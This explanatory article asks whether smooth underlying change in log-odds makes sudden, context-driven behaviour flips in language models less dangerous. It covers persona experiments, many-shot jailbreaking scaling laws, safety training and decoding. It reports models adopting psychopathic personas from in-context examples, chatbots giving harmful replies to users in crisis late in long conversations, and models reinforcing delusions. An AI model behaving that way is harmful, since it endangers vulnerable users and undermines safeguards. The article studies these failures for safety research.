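# Does Smooth Underlying Change Make Sudden, Context-Driven Shifts in AI Behaviour Less Dangerous?

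## How context changes what a language model does

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on this kind of AI system. What the model writes depends on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers that the developer sets during training and normally doesn't change afterwards. The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output, including instructions, the conversation so far, documents and the results of any tools it has used. The context grows with every message, and sometimes the model starts to behave quite differently as a result. For example, a chatbot may grant a request that it has already refused many times.

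A model's behaviour can switch suddenly while the probabilities behind its outputs change gradually. AI safety researchers disagree about whether the gradual change makes the switch any less dangerous. Understanding their disagreement requires knowing how a model turns probabilities into words.

### From logits to words

A model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides the result by the total for all tokens:

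p(token) = e^(logit of that token) / sum of e^(logit) over all tokens

The probabilities that come out are all above zero and add up to one.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) gave models a statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants, and asked them to answer Yes or No to whether it was something they would say. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit is 1 for Yes and 4 for No, and that these are the only two tokens. Since e^1 is about 2.7 and e^4 is about 54.6, Yes has a probability of 2.7 / 57.3, or 4.7%, and No has the remaining 95.3%.

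The log-probability of an answer is the natural logarithm of its probability, here about −3.05 for Yes and −0.05 for No. The log-odds of Yes, written L, are the first minus the second, or −3. L also equals the difference between the two logits, because the softmax divides the exponentials of both logits by the same total. With two options, the probability of Yes is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)), an S-shaped curve called the sigmoid.

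| Log-odds L of Yes over No | Odds, Yes to No | Probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 to 403 | 0.25% |
| −4 | 1 to 55 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 1 to 7.4 | 12% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% |
| 6 | 403 to 1 | 99.75% |

The rows are evenly spaced in log-odds, but the probabilities are close together at both ends. Going from −6 to −4 multiplies the chance of a Yes by about seven but would hardly show on a chart of probabilities, while going from −2 to 0 adds 38 percentage points.

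A decoding rule picks each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token (the "argmax"), while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. At L = −6, greedy decoding gives No every time, while sampling gives Yes about once in 400 tries. Temperature divides all the logits before the softmax. Values above 1 flatten the probabilities, and values below 1 sharpen them. A temperature of 2 would turn L = −6 into L = −3 and raise the chance of a Yes from 0.25% to 4.7%. A temperature of 0.5 would turn L = −6 into L = −12 and lower the chance to about six in a million.

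Each token the model generates joins the context for the next one, and the whole computation runs again. The probability of a full reply is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Most behaviours that matter, such as refusing a request, can be worded in too many ways for anyone to add up the probabilities of all the replies that count. Bigelow and colleagues used Yes-or-No questions partly to avoid this problem, since the logits for the two answers can be read directly from the model.

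### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Developers change a model's behaviour by training it, which adjusts its weights. Behaviour also changes when the weights stay the same and only the context differs, which researchers call in-context learning. In the classic case, a prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, and the model then performs the task on a new item. The term also covers much looser cases, such as following instructions, picking up the gist of a conversation, and working with a language that is new to the model and introduced in the prompt.

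In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models a list of coin flips that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. The models continued short lists with flips that looked random, but switched to repeating the pattern strictly when the list was longer. The researchers measured how much probability the model gave to correct continuations six flips long. Only 3 of the 64 possible continuations fit the pattern, so blind guessing would give them a total of about 5%. As the list grew, the measured probability followed an S-shaped curve, with a sharp rise between two fairly flat stretches. GPT-3.5 is a very old model by now, but the setting is so simple that little besides the length of the list can explain the change.

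### What counts as a flip

A flip is a change in a model's behaviour from one kind to another, caused by a change in context while the weights stay fixed. An example is a model going from random-looking coin tosses to strict repetition. Different replies sampled from the same context don't count as a flip, because the context hasn't changed.

The Yes-or-No experiment of 2026 produced more troubling flips. Bigelow and colleagues filled the context with in-context examples, which are pairs of questions and answers that show the model a behaviour to continue. Each answer was the one a particular persona would give. Three of the personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and two more held nihilistic views that ordinary safety training tends to suppress. Each persona had a set of 1,000 questions and would answer Yes to half of them and No to the rest, so a model could not match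 the persona just by agreeing more often.

With few examples in the context, the models mostly gave their usual answers. As examples accumulated, the probability of the persona's answer rose slowly at first, then quickly once it neared 50%, and then levelled off. The whole change took fewer than 128 examples. The researchers mainly tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and checked the results on two others of similar size. The experiment is good evidence that such flips exist, but the researchers chose these personas partly because models adopt them quickly, so it is weak evidence of how common the flips are. It is also weak evidence about the much larger models now in use.

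The other example is ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 26, 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges than in long ones. As a conversation grows, it wrote, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions an intent to die, and then, "after many messages over a long period of time," give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented, even though the model's weights don't change during the conversation.

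OpenAI did not explain why this happens. One likely contributor is that a model's own replies become part of its context. In the system card for GPT-5.1 (the safety report released with the model), OpenAI described its hard tests as typically very long conversations, with undesired behaviour from earlier models already included in the previous turns. A bad reply in the history probably works much like an in-context example, making another bad reply more likely.

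The August statement no longer fairly describes the current product. Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. OpenAI then moved to a harder test, in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes and a grader checks every reply instead of only the final one. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of acceptable replies in such conversations about self-harm: 84.2% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 97.6% for GPT-5.2, 92.4% for GPT-5.3 and 91.3% for GPT-5.5. All the later models scored higher than GPT-5.1 Instant, but scores have fallen since GPT-5.2. The simulated users were adversarial, and ordinary conversations go wrong far less often.

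Later in May 2026 the company changed the way ChatGPT uses earlier parts of a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where the danger was to other people. These improvements are hard to interpret because the company did not give the starting rates. A request that looks harmless alone can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI trained the model to become more cautious in that case, so some flips are what a developer wants. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports further gains on conversations in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent.

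The most recent and best figure comes from OpenAI. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, citing a Wall Street Journal report of October 10, 2026, says that OpenAI found roughly 99% of its newer models' replies complied with policy in extended simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The company still listed long conversations among the situations where its improvements have to hold up.

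Outside evidence supports this. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published an evaluation of 77 variants of models from several developers, based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis. It found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The newest ones reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o and others of its generation. Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as helping with a farewell note.

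The weakness that OpenAI described in 2025 is thus much smaller now, but it remains. These tests count acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and do not track the log-odds behind the replies. The hotline case is therefore a clear example of a flip, but it does not show whether anything underneath changed gradually. Finding that out requires experiments like the one with personas.

A flip happens within a single model as its context grows, perhaps during one afternoon's conversation. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra is not a flip, because OpenAI trained new models with new weights. The better-known dispute over "emergent abilities" is also about differences between models, specifically whether skills appear suddenly as model size increases.

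### The two arguments

Suppose the log-odds of a harmful reply over a safe one rise gradually during a conversation until the model's behaviour flips. One side argues that the flip is a real break because a deployed model acts on the world through its outputs. A person in crisis reads a reply and never sees its probability, and a computer that takes commands from a model runs the command it receives. If the model answers one message with a hotline number and a later one with a forbidden answer, the user has met two different behaviours with nothing in between. On this view, the second answer is no less harmful because the log-odds rose from −1 to 1 in small steps, so the smooth change underneath does not protect the people who use the model.

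The other side replies that gradual change gives people time. If L was −6 early in a conversation and −4 later, someone measuring it could extend the trend and estimate how much more context would bring it to zero, where the harmful reply becomes the more likely one. They could also monitor L and end the conversation or bring in a human before it reaches zero. Bigelow and colleagues describe the shifts in their experiments as sudden and dramatic, but they also report predicting where the shifts occur with a belief-dynamics model, a formula that treats context as evidence. On this argument, the danger of a flip depends partly on whether anyone could have predicted it, and smooth change makes prediction possible.

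## What it means for the underlying change to be smooth

The argument for forecasting assumes that something beneath a model's outputs changes gradually as the context grows. Researchers have measured three quantities that might change this way, which are the log-odds between two behaviours, the probability of one behaviour, and the model's internal representations. These representations (also called activations) are long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token before producing its logits. Any of the three can change slowly while another changes quickly, so whether the change counts as smooth depends on which one is measured.

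The sigmoid converts log-odds (L) into probability (p), and a small change in L always makes a small change in p. The curve is steepest at p = 50%, where p rises by about a quarter of the rise in L, so raising L by 0.1 never adds more than about 2.5 percentage points to p. But when p is close to 0% or 100%, even a large change in L can barely change p.

Internal representations are less closely tied to both. The model computes its logits from the representations in its last layer, but many changes inside a model have little or no effect on its answer to a particular question.

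### Steep curves and breaks

In mathematics, a function is continuous if you can make the change in its output as small as you like by making the change in its input small enough. This definition doesn't help with context, which grows in whole tokens and so can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. For context, "smooth" can only mean that each step makes a small change compared with the whole shift from one behaviour to the other.

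Smoothness in this sense is a matter of degree, and it depends on what counts as a step and how the context grows. One more example of the same kind might raise L by 0.03, while a sentence that changes the subject might raise it by 5. The laws in this section describe the first kind of growth and give little information about a sudden change of input.

A steep curve can easily look like a break when the measurements are far apart. Experimenters often double the number of examples at each test (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and a chart that spaces the doublings evenly squeezes the later examples together. Measuring at more points distinguishes the two. A steep curve then separates into many small steps, but a break stays the same size because the whole change happens between two neighbouring contexts.

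### Deriving the belief-dynamics model

The formula that Bigelow and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in March 2026 starts with two rival explanations of the text in the context. Either the answers come from the target persona, or they come from anything else. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two explanations after some evidence: take the odds beforehand and multiply them by how much better one explanation predicts the evidence than the other does. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

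L = log(prior odds) + log(likelihood ratio)

The prior odds describe the model before it has read any examples. Their logarithm, b, is a constant. If a model with an empty context gives the persona's answer 0.25% of the time, b is −6.

The likelihood ratio needs two assumptions. The first is that an explanation loses credit in proportion to the number of answers that contradict it. In these experiments, all N example answers in the context fit the persona and contradict the rival explanation. On this assumption alone, the evidence for the persona would grow linearly with N, so the hundredth example would count as much as the first.

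In real models, though, later examples have less effect than earlier ones. The second assumption is therefore that the nth example adds only about A/n^α to the log-odds, where A is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Together, the first N examples add approximately A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α), and Bigelow and colleagues write γ for the constant A/(1 − α). They took this discount from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which used a similar Bayesian approach to predict how small models behave at different stages of training.

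Putting the two parts together gives the belief-dynamics model:

L = b + γN^(1−α)

The sigmoid then turns L into p, the probability of the persona's answer.

An intermediate formula in the paper has both signs reversed, which would mean that examples make the persona less likely. The final formula, used here, has the correct signs.

The formula describes how answers vary with the number of examples. Its accuracy doesn't depend on whether anything inside the model resembles a belief, so the word "belief" should not be taken too literally.

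### A worked example

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and 1 − α = 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they give a curve with a realistic shape.

| Examples in context (N) | Log-odds L | Probability of the persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.00 | 0.25% |
| 8 | −3.70 | 2.4% |
| 16 | −2.97 | 4.9% |
| 28 | −2.21 | 9.9% |
| 64 | −0.72 | 33% |
| 88 | −0.01 | 50% |
| 128 | 0.96 | 72% |
| 192 | 2.19 | 90% |
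| 256 | 3.19 | 96% |

The log-odds reach zero when N^0.4 = 6, so the crossing point N* is 6^2.5, or about 88 examples. In general, N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)). A smooth curve does not by itself mean that anyone can work out N* in advance for a real model.

The log-odds change fastest at the very beginning. The first example adds 1, the tenth adds 0.10 and the 88th adds less than 0.03. The probability changes fastest later, with its largest single step, about 0.7 percentage points, at around the 69th example. It passes 10% near 28 examples and 90% near 192. No single example makes much difference, and the curve has no break. But it looks like a sudden takeover on a chart with evenly spaced doublings, because the probability rises from 12% to 72% in the two doublings between 32 and 128 examples.

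The personas in the actual experiments took over faster than this, within 128 examples.

### How well the formula fits

The researchers had a second way of changing the model's answers, which they called activation steering. Instead of adding text, they added a list of numbers to the model's activations at one layer. To find the list, they took the average activations for persona-like answers and subtracted the average for the opposite answers. They could then multiply it by any strength m before adding it. The full formula has an extra term for this:

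L = a × m + b + γN^(1−α)

Steering is useful for studying smoothness because m, unlike N, can vary continuously. For the three harmful personas, the log-odds rose roughly linearly as m went from −3 to 3. For the two nihilistic personas, this held between −1.5 and 1.5. Outside a limited range the pattern broke down, and the answers drifted towards 50% even when the context was full of examples. Steering had no clear effect in one other small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

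Bigelow and colleagues fitted a, b, γ and α to Llama-3.1-8B's average answers at many combinations of context length and steering strength. Each time, they left out some steering strengths and used the fitted formula to predict the answers at those strengths. Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.96 on a task with three possible answers instead of two, where the model had to learn swapped labels for the mood of financial news. The lowest correlation was 0.87, for harmless traits that the models tended to show anyway.

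These numbers are impressive, but they are weaker evidence of smoothness than they look. Almost any rising S-shaped formula will correlate strongly with rising S-shaped data, and a small jump in the data would barely lower the correlation. Also, the data left out of the fit differed in steering strength, while the fit itself used contexts of every length, so the 0.98 does not test whether the formula can predict behaviour in long contexts from short ones.

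The bigger problem is that averaging can hide sudden changes. Bigelow and colleagues report that the formula fits averages of the model's behaviour better than the raw data. Suppose that on each of 1,000 questions the log-odds jump from −6 to 6 at a single example, but at a different example for each question. The average over all the questions would still rise in a gradual S-curve, and the formula could fit it almost perfectly. Nothing in the published fits suggests that the models behave this extremely. But a user has one conversation with a model, and a smooth average does not guarantee that the log-odds in that conversation move smoothly. Testing this would require following single questions while lengthening the same context one example at a time.

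The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B as closely as it fitted the small models, with a correlation of 0.98, but the 70B model began to match the persona after only a few examples. In the worked example, raising γ from 1 to 4 moves the crossing point from 88 examples to about 3. The probability then goes from 0.25% to 12%, 33%, 55% and 72% over the first four examples. The curve is still mathematically smooth, but context comes in whole examples, and each of these four adds between 12 and 22 percentage points. Measuring the change token by token might not make the steps much smaller, because most of the information in each example arrives in one token, the Yes or No. If more capable models generally learn faster from context, the claim that each step makes only a small change will be less true of them.

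### Power laws and Bayesian scaling laws

The idea that in-context learning follows a simple curve is older than the belief-dynamics model. In 2024, Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured how the log-probability of harmful responses changed when the context held up to hundreds of examples of similar behaviour. They tested models such as Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now mainly of historical interest. The results followed a power law:

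average of −log(p) = C × n^(−s) + K

Here n is the number of examples, C sets the starting level, s sets how fast the model learns from the context, and K is a floor. Suppose C is 6, s is 0.5 and K is zero. With one example, −log(p) is 6, so p is 0.25%. With 4 examples p is 5%, with 16 it is 22%, and with 64 it is 47%. Each fourfold increase in examples halves −log(p), so the points fall on a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes.

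Instead of counting harmful responses, Anil and colleagues preferred to measure log-probabilities, which show a trend even when harmful responses are still too rare to appear in a sample. They found similar power laws on ordinary tasks, including trivia and common-sense questions, which suggests that the harmful cases are instances of normal in-context learning. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from context, which fits the later result for Llama-3.1-70B.

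A power law summarises the data without explaining it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from Bayes' rule instead. In the simplest version, the model divides its credence between two tasks. It would give the next example a probability of P1 if it were certain of the target task and P2 if it were certain of the other. Its actual prediction is a weighted average:

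p = w × P1 + (1 − w) × P2

The weight w starts at the prior probability of the target task and grows with the evidence. Rearranging the formula shows that the log-odds of w rise in a straight line:

log-odds of w = log(prior odds) + k × n × log(P1/P2)

The constant k measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. The formula has the same structure as the belief-dynamics model, a starting point plus accumulated evidence, but it doesn't discount later examples.

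The discount affects how gradual the change is. Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −6 and crosses zero at 88 examples. If evidence accumulates linearly and p follows the log-odds directly, the probability passes 10% near 56 examples and 90% near 120. With the discount in the worked example, the figures were 28 and 192. Both curves are smooth and have the same start and crossing point, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes 164 examples with the discount, compared with 64 without it.

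None of these laws clearly fits real models better than the others. Arora and colleagues compared their Bayesian law with two kinds of power law and a logistic curve on seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The average error, as a share of the average probability, was 16.3% for the Bayesian law, 16.0% for the logistic curve, and 16.4% and 16.8% for the power laws. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law did better in one test with small models that the researchers trained on artificial data. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an error of 4.9%, compared with 6.2% for the best alternative.

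Other laws fit about as well, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. The case for smoothness does not depend on models being Bayesian, because all four laws are smooth curves that describe average behaviour reasonably well. However, the comparison cannot rule out breaks, because none of the four laws contains one.

### What safety training changes

These laws separate a model's starting point from the rate at which examples move it. This matters for safety because training could change either. In the worked example, lowering b from −6 to −9 cuts the initial probability from 0.25% to 0.01% and moves the crossing point from 88 examples to 243. The crossing still happens if the context is long enough, whereas reducing γ to zero would prevent it.

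Anil and colleagues followed Claude 2.0 models through supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate good responses, and reinforcement learning, where it learns from scores. Both made harmful responses less likely at the outset, but neither reduced the exponent s. Training on examples of the problem itself, with harmless final answers, had the same result. The models needed more examples before they showed the harmful behaviour, but the trend towards it was as strong as before.

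Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by fitting their law to Llama-3.1-8B before and after Meta's instruction tuning. The tuned version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but the weight on that behaviour still approached its maximum as examples accumulated. In their artificial models, however, small amounts of fine-tuning mainly shifted the prior, while larger amounts also changed what the model had learned about each task. Training on pairs of better and worse answers had a larger effect on what the model had learned.

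Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), however, found in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that training could flatten the slope as well as raise the starting point. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and others containing many bad replies followed by a good one. On a set of insulting replies, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, where a negative slope means that more examples make the bad reply more likely. On one set of harmful questions, the slope stayed negative, and they estimated that failures would begin at around 256 examples.

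The two studies may disagree because they trained on contexts of different lengths. Anil and colleagues used at most 10 examples per context in training and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on contexts with as many as 65 examples and tested with up to 48. Because their tests stayed within the range of lengths used in training, the flat slope they found does not show that the slope stays flat in longer contexts. Still, the result is good evidence that training can change the rate, at least in a small model and over a limited range.

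### When the model's internals reorganise

Yes-or-No questions are an easy case because the two answers stay the same and only the balance between them changes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, studied a harder case, in which a model has to pick up a new structure from the context. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as apple, sand and math, at random on a four-by-four grid. They took a random walk, moving from each word to one of its neighbours, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the resulting list of words but not the grid. The model had to continue the list with a neighbour of the last word.

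After several hundred words, a map of the grid appeared inside the model. The researchers averaged the activations for each word, reduced them to two dimensions, and found neighbouring words next to each other. To measure this, they used a quantity known as the Dirichlet energy:

E = sum, over all neighbouring pairs, of (distance between their representations)²

The energy is low when neighbours on the grid are close together inside the model. It fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb quickly.

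Park and colleagues describe the reorganisation of the model's internals as sudden, but their measurements are weaker evidence against smooth underlying change than that word suggests. Accuracy improved slowly up to a certain amount of context and then much faster, and they located the turning point by fitting two straight lines that met at a corner. Accuracy just after the corner was almost the same as just before it. They compared this to a second-order phase transition in physics, in which the rate at which a quantity changes jumps but the quantity itself doesn't. They call the comparison loose, because testing it properly would take graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100.

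The experiment does not show a break in the representations, but it also cannot rule one out. Each measurement averaged the activations over the previous 50 words, so a jump at one word would have appeared as a slope about 50 words long.

In a variation, the researchers used the days of the week in a scrambled order. The model learned to follow the new order, but its representations kept the normal cycle of days as their main pattern, with the new order alongside it in other dimensions. An old structure and a new one can evidently coexist while behaviour shifts from one to the other.

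Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, connected this experiment to the belief-dynamics model. They fitted almost the same formula to the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a minimum p0 and a maximum q:

accuracy = p0 + (q − p0) / (1 + e^(−(b + γN^(1−α))))

The formula gives a tipping length N*, the length at which the model's accuracy is halfway between its old and new values. It is calculated the same way as in the persona experiments. The researchers then mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring. The grid's tipping length increased with the ring's share of the text. When the shares were equal, both structures appeared in the representations at once, in separate dimensions.

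A smooth formula can describe a change that other researchers had called sudden. However, Kowalyshyn and colleagues compared their curve only with other S-shaped curves, not with the two straight lines of Park and colleagues. Nobody has shown which shape describes the data better. When the grid and the ring shared the same words, the fit's estimate of the starting point was also the lowest value the software allowed, −15, which makes the numbers in that condition unreliable. The evidence that the representations change in step with behaviour is weak too. The researchers' version of the Dirichlet energy should have fallen as the ring took shape, but it rose from 0.785 to 0.828, with an uncertainty of 0.076.

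Researchers also disagree about whether the model uses its map of the grid to make predictions. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes that the model copies instead. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the model predicts "bird" when "apple" comes up again, which is always a correct answer on a random walk. Components called induction heads are known to do this kind of copying. Switching off the 32 strongest cut accuracy from about 90% to 40% but left the map intact, while switching off 32 random components cut accuracy only to about 85%. The map seems to come from other components, which mix each word's representation with that of the word before it. Arditi produced a similar map by applying one round of this mixing to random numbers. He doesn't know why the real map takes so long to appear when the components that do the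 mixing are active from the start.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues think that copying and a more general grasp of the structure both contribute. In one test, they ran the model on a walk around the ring and replaced its activations at the last word with those from a walk on the grid. The model then favoured that word's neighbours on the grid, even for pairs of words that had never been adjacent in the ring walk. This is weak evidence against copying, because the grid walk was 1,400 words long and almost certainly contained those pairs many times.

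*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest sign that a model's representations can change without a matching change in its behaviour. It tests four open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, on the same kind of walk. The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was part of their own reply, but often failed when it was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new turn. The internal map was equally good in both cases, and making the walk longer did not fix the problem. A researcher who tracked only the representations would have seen the new structure form steadily in both cases, and could not have told which would produce the new behaviour.

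## How small changes in probability become different outputs

A decoding rule turns token probabilities, which can change by tiny amounts, into a definite Yes or No. How abruptly the output changes depends heavily on the rule.

### The 89th example

With two possible answers, greedy decoding gives Yes if the log-odds of Yes, L, are above zero and No if they are below. A graph of the output against L is therefore a step function with a jump at zero. Sampling chooses Yes with probability p, so the chance of a Yes changes only as fast as p does.

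In one conversation from the worked example, the context contains 88 persona examples, L is −0.005, and the probability of the persona's answer is 49.9%. An 89th example raises L to 0.022 and the probability to 50.6%, so under greedy decoding the model switches from its usual answer to the persona's. The first 88 examples had raised the probability by almost 50 percentage points without changing the output, while the 89th raised it by less than one point. The output then stays the same as further examples raise the probability to 96%.

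Under sampling, adding the 89th example hardly matters. About seven more answers out of 1,000 would match the persona with 89 examples than with 88. But sampling would also have produced the persona's answer occasionally from the start, whereas greedy decoding never produces it before the crossing point and always produces it afterwards.

Temperature covers the range between these two cases. At temperature T, the probability of the persona's answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−L/T)). Dividing L by a positive number never changes its sign, so the crossing point stays between 88 and 89 examples at every temperature. Only the steepness changes:

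| Temperature | Probability at 88 examples | Probability at 89 examples | Examples at which it passes 10% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.9% | 50.6% | 28 and 192 |
| 0.5 | 49.8% | 51.1% | 53 and 134 |
| 0.1 | 48.8% | 55.5% | 80 and 96 |
| 0.01 | 37.9% | 90.2% | 87 and 89 |
| Greedy (the limit at zero) | 0% | 100% | 88 and 89 |

The log-odds are the same in every row. A setting unrelated to what the model learned from its context determines whether the behaviour changes over 164 examples or over one.

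Users of the leading commercial models often can't choose the temperature. In 2025, Microsoft listed temperature among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models did not support on its cloud service. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tests language models on an economics exam, reports that DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. These models sample in whatever way their developers have chosen, so the coin toss probably describes them better than the step function does. Microsoft's list also included log-probabilities, so outside users of those models could not read L directly.

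### How many decisions are close to a tie

A small change in the log-odds alters a greedy output only if the decision was already close. The usual measure of closeness is the margin, the gap in log-probability between the most probable token and the runner-up. With two answers, the margin is the absolute value of L. How often small changes alter the output therefore depends on how many of a model's decisions have margins near zero.

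Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this on a large scale. Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The nine kinds of alteration included rounding the weights to fewer digits, deleting some weights, removing whole layers and adding random noise. Each copy read the same text as its original, and Felicio measured the share of positions where their most probable next tokens differed, which the paper calls the flip rate. These flips differ from those discussed so far because they come from changing the model while the context stays the same.

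For small changes, the share follows a simple rule:

share of changed tokens ≈ density of margins near zero × average shift in margin / 2

The density is the share of positions per unit of margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of positions have a margin below 0.1, which is a density of 0.2. A shift of 0.05 towards a tie overturns every decision with a margin below 0.05, or 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of all decisions. If shifts widen margins as often as they narrow them, only half as many decisions change, or 0.5%. Felicio tested this assumption and found that a median of 50.4% of shifts at close decisions narrowed the margin. The observed share of changed decisions was 0.93 to 1.09 times the predicted share, depending on the kind of text.

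Felicio also compared the share of changed tokens with total variation, which is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. If Yes goes from 30% to 31% and No from 70% to 69%, the total variation is one percentage point. Across the 802 copies, the median ratio of the two measures was 1.05, and 95% of the copies fell between 0.89 and 1.29. So when an average of 1% of the probability moves, the top token changes at about 1% of positions.

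The two-answer case shows why the ratio is close to one. A small shift d in the log-odds moves the probability by about d × p(1 − p). The area under p(1 − p) for margins from zero upwards is one half, so if margins are spread evenly over that range, the average probability moved is density × d / 2, the same expression as for changed tokens. In real models, large margins are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio, and probability also moves among tokens outside the top two, which lowers it. These two effects nearly cancel.

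The ratio held up well on new data. Felicio registered predictions before testing eight of the models on computer code, and their ratios were between 0.98 and 1.05. In a second registered test with three new models, the median ratio for one of them fell to 0.91 on code.

These results suggest that greedy decoding greatly exaggerates changes in probability when the most likely tokens are nearly tied and hides them otherwise, so it does not exaggerate them on average. One conversation can therefore switch abruptly even though the total across many conversations changes gradually.

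However, Felicio altered the models and kept the text fixed, whereas in a flip the context changes and the model stays the same. Nobody seems to have tested whether the formula applies to changes in context. The factor of one half in particular may not hold, because compression widens and narrows margins about equally often, while an extra persona example pushes every answer towards the persona. Early in the context, when most answers still go against the persona, this would narrow most of the margins. Felicio warns against applying the results even to fine-tuned models without first checking that they hold.

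One of Felicio's results does carry over to changes caused by context, because its proof uses only the probabilities before and after the change. If the most probable token changes, the total variation at that position must be at least half of the original lead in probability. Suppose a model gives 80% to a token that begins a refusal and 10% to its nearest rival. The refusal can't lose first place until at least 35 percentage points of probability have moved. If each new example moves at most one point, this takes at least 35 examples. A wide lead therefore guarantees a delay before a flip only if each step is small, and it doesn't protect against a single message that moves 35 points at once.

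### When one token commits the rest of an answer

In the persona experiments, the answer ended after a single token. In a longer reply, an early token can decide most of what follows. Suppose the first token begins either a refusal or a compliant answer, and the chance of a compliant beginning is 49.9% with 88 examples and 50.6% with 89. Suppose also that 95% of compliant beginnings lead to a fully compliant reply, compared with 2% of beginnings that are refusals. If the operator samples the first token, the chance of a fully compliant reply rises from 48.4% to 49.1%. If the operator always takes the more probable first token, it rises from 2% to 95%.

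The probability of a whole answer can also change faster than that of any single token, even when no token choice is close to a tie. For example, a harmful computer command might work only if all ten of its tokens are right. If a longer context raises the probability of each token from 70% to 90%, the chance of sampling the whole command rises from 2.8% to 35%. The command becomes 12 times as likely, although each token becomes only about 1.3 times as likely.

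In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for single tokens that redirect an answer, which they called forking tokens. They studied GPT-3.5, so the findings are now mostly of historical interest, but later work has built on the method. For each question, they generated one answer by greedy decoding, then went through it token by token. At each position they tried every token with a probability of at least 5%, let the model finish the answer 30 times from there, and recorded the final answers. This showed how likely each final answer was at every point in the text. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens.

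One question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At first, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the model named Mia Sara, and nearly every continuation from there ended with that answer. The model was using greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step, yet it reached an answer that had initially been less likely than Robin Tunney.

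Some forking tokens looked trivial. In a word problem about electricity, the most likely final answer was either $3,528 or $504, both wrong, depending on whether GPT-3.5 opened a bracket or wrote "by".

Bigelow and colleagues tested 30 questions per task and found that the frequency of sudden changes varied a lot between tasks. At least one occurred in 63% of answers to a letter puzzle, 43% of answers to general knowledge questions, 27% to 32% of answers to two sets of maths problems and a set of multi-step questions, 7% of short stories and none of the answers about coin flips. They also estimated how often sampling would reach the end of an answer without picking a token that led to very different outcomes. The average ranged from 13% to 33%, depending on the task.

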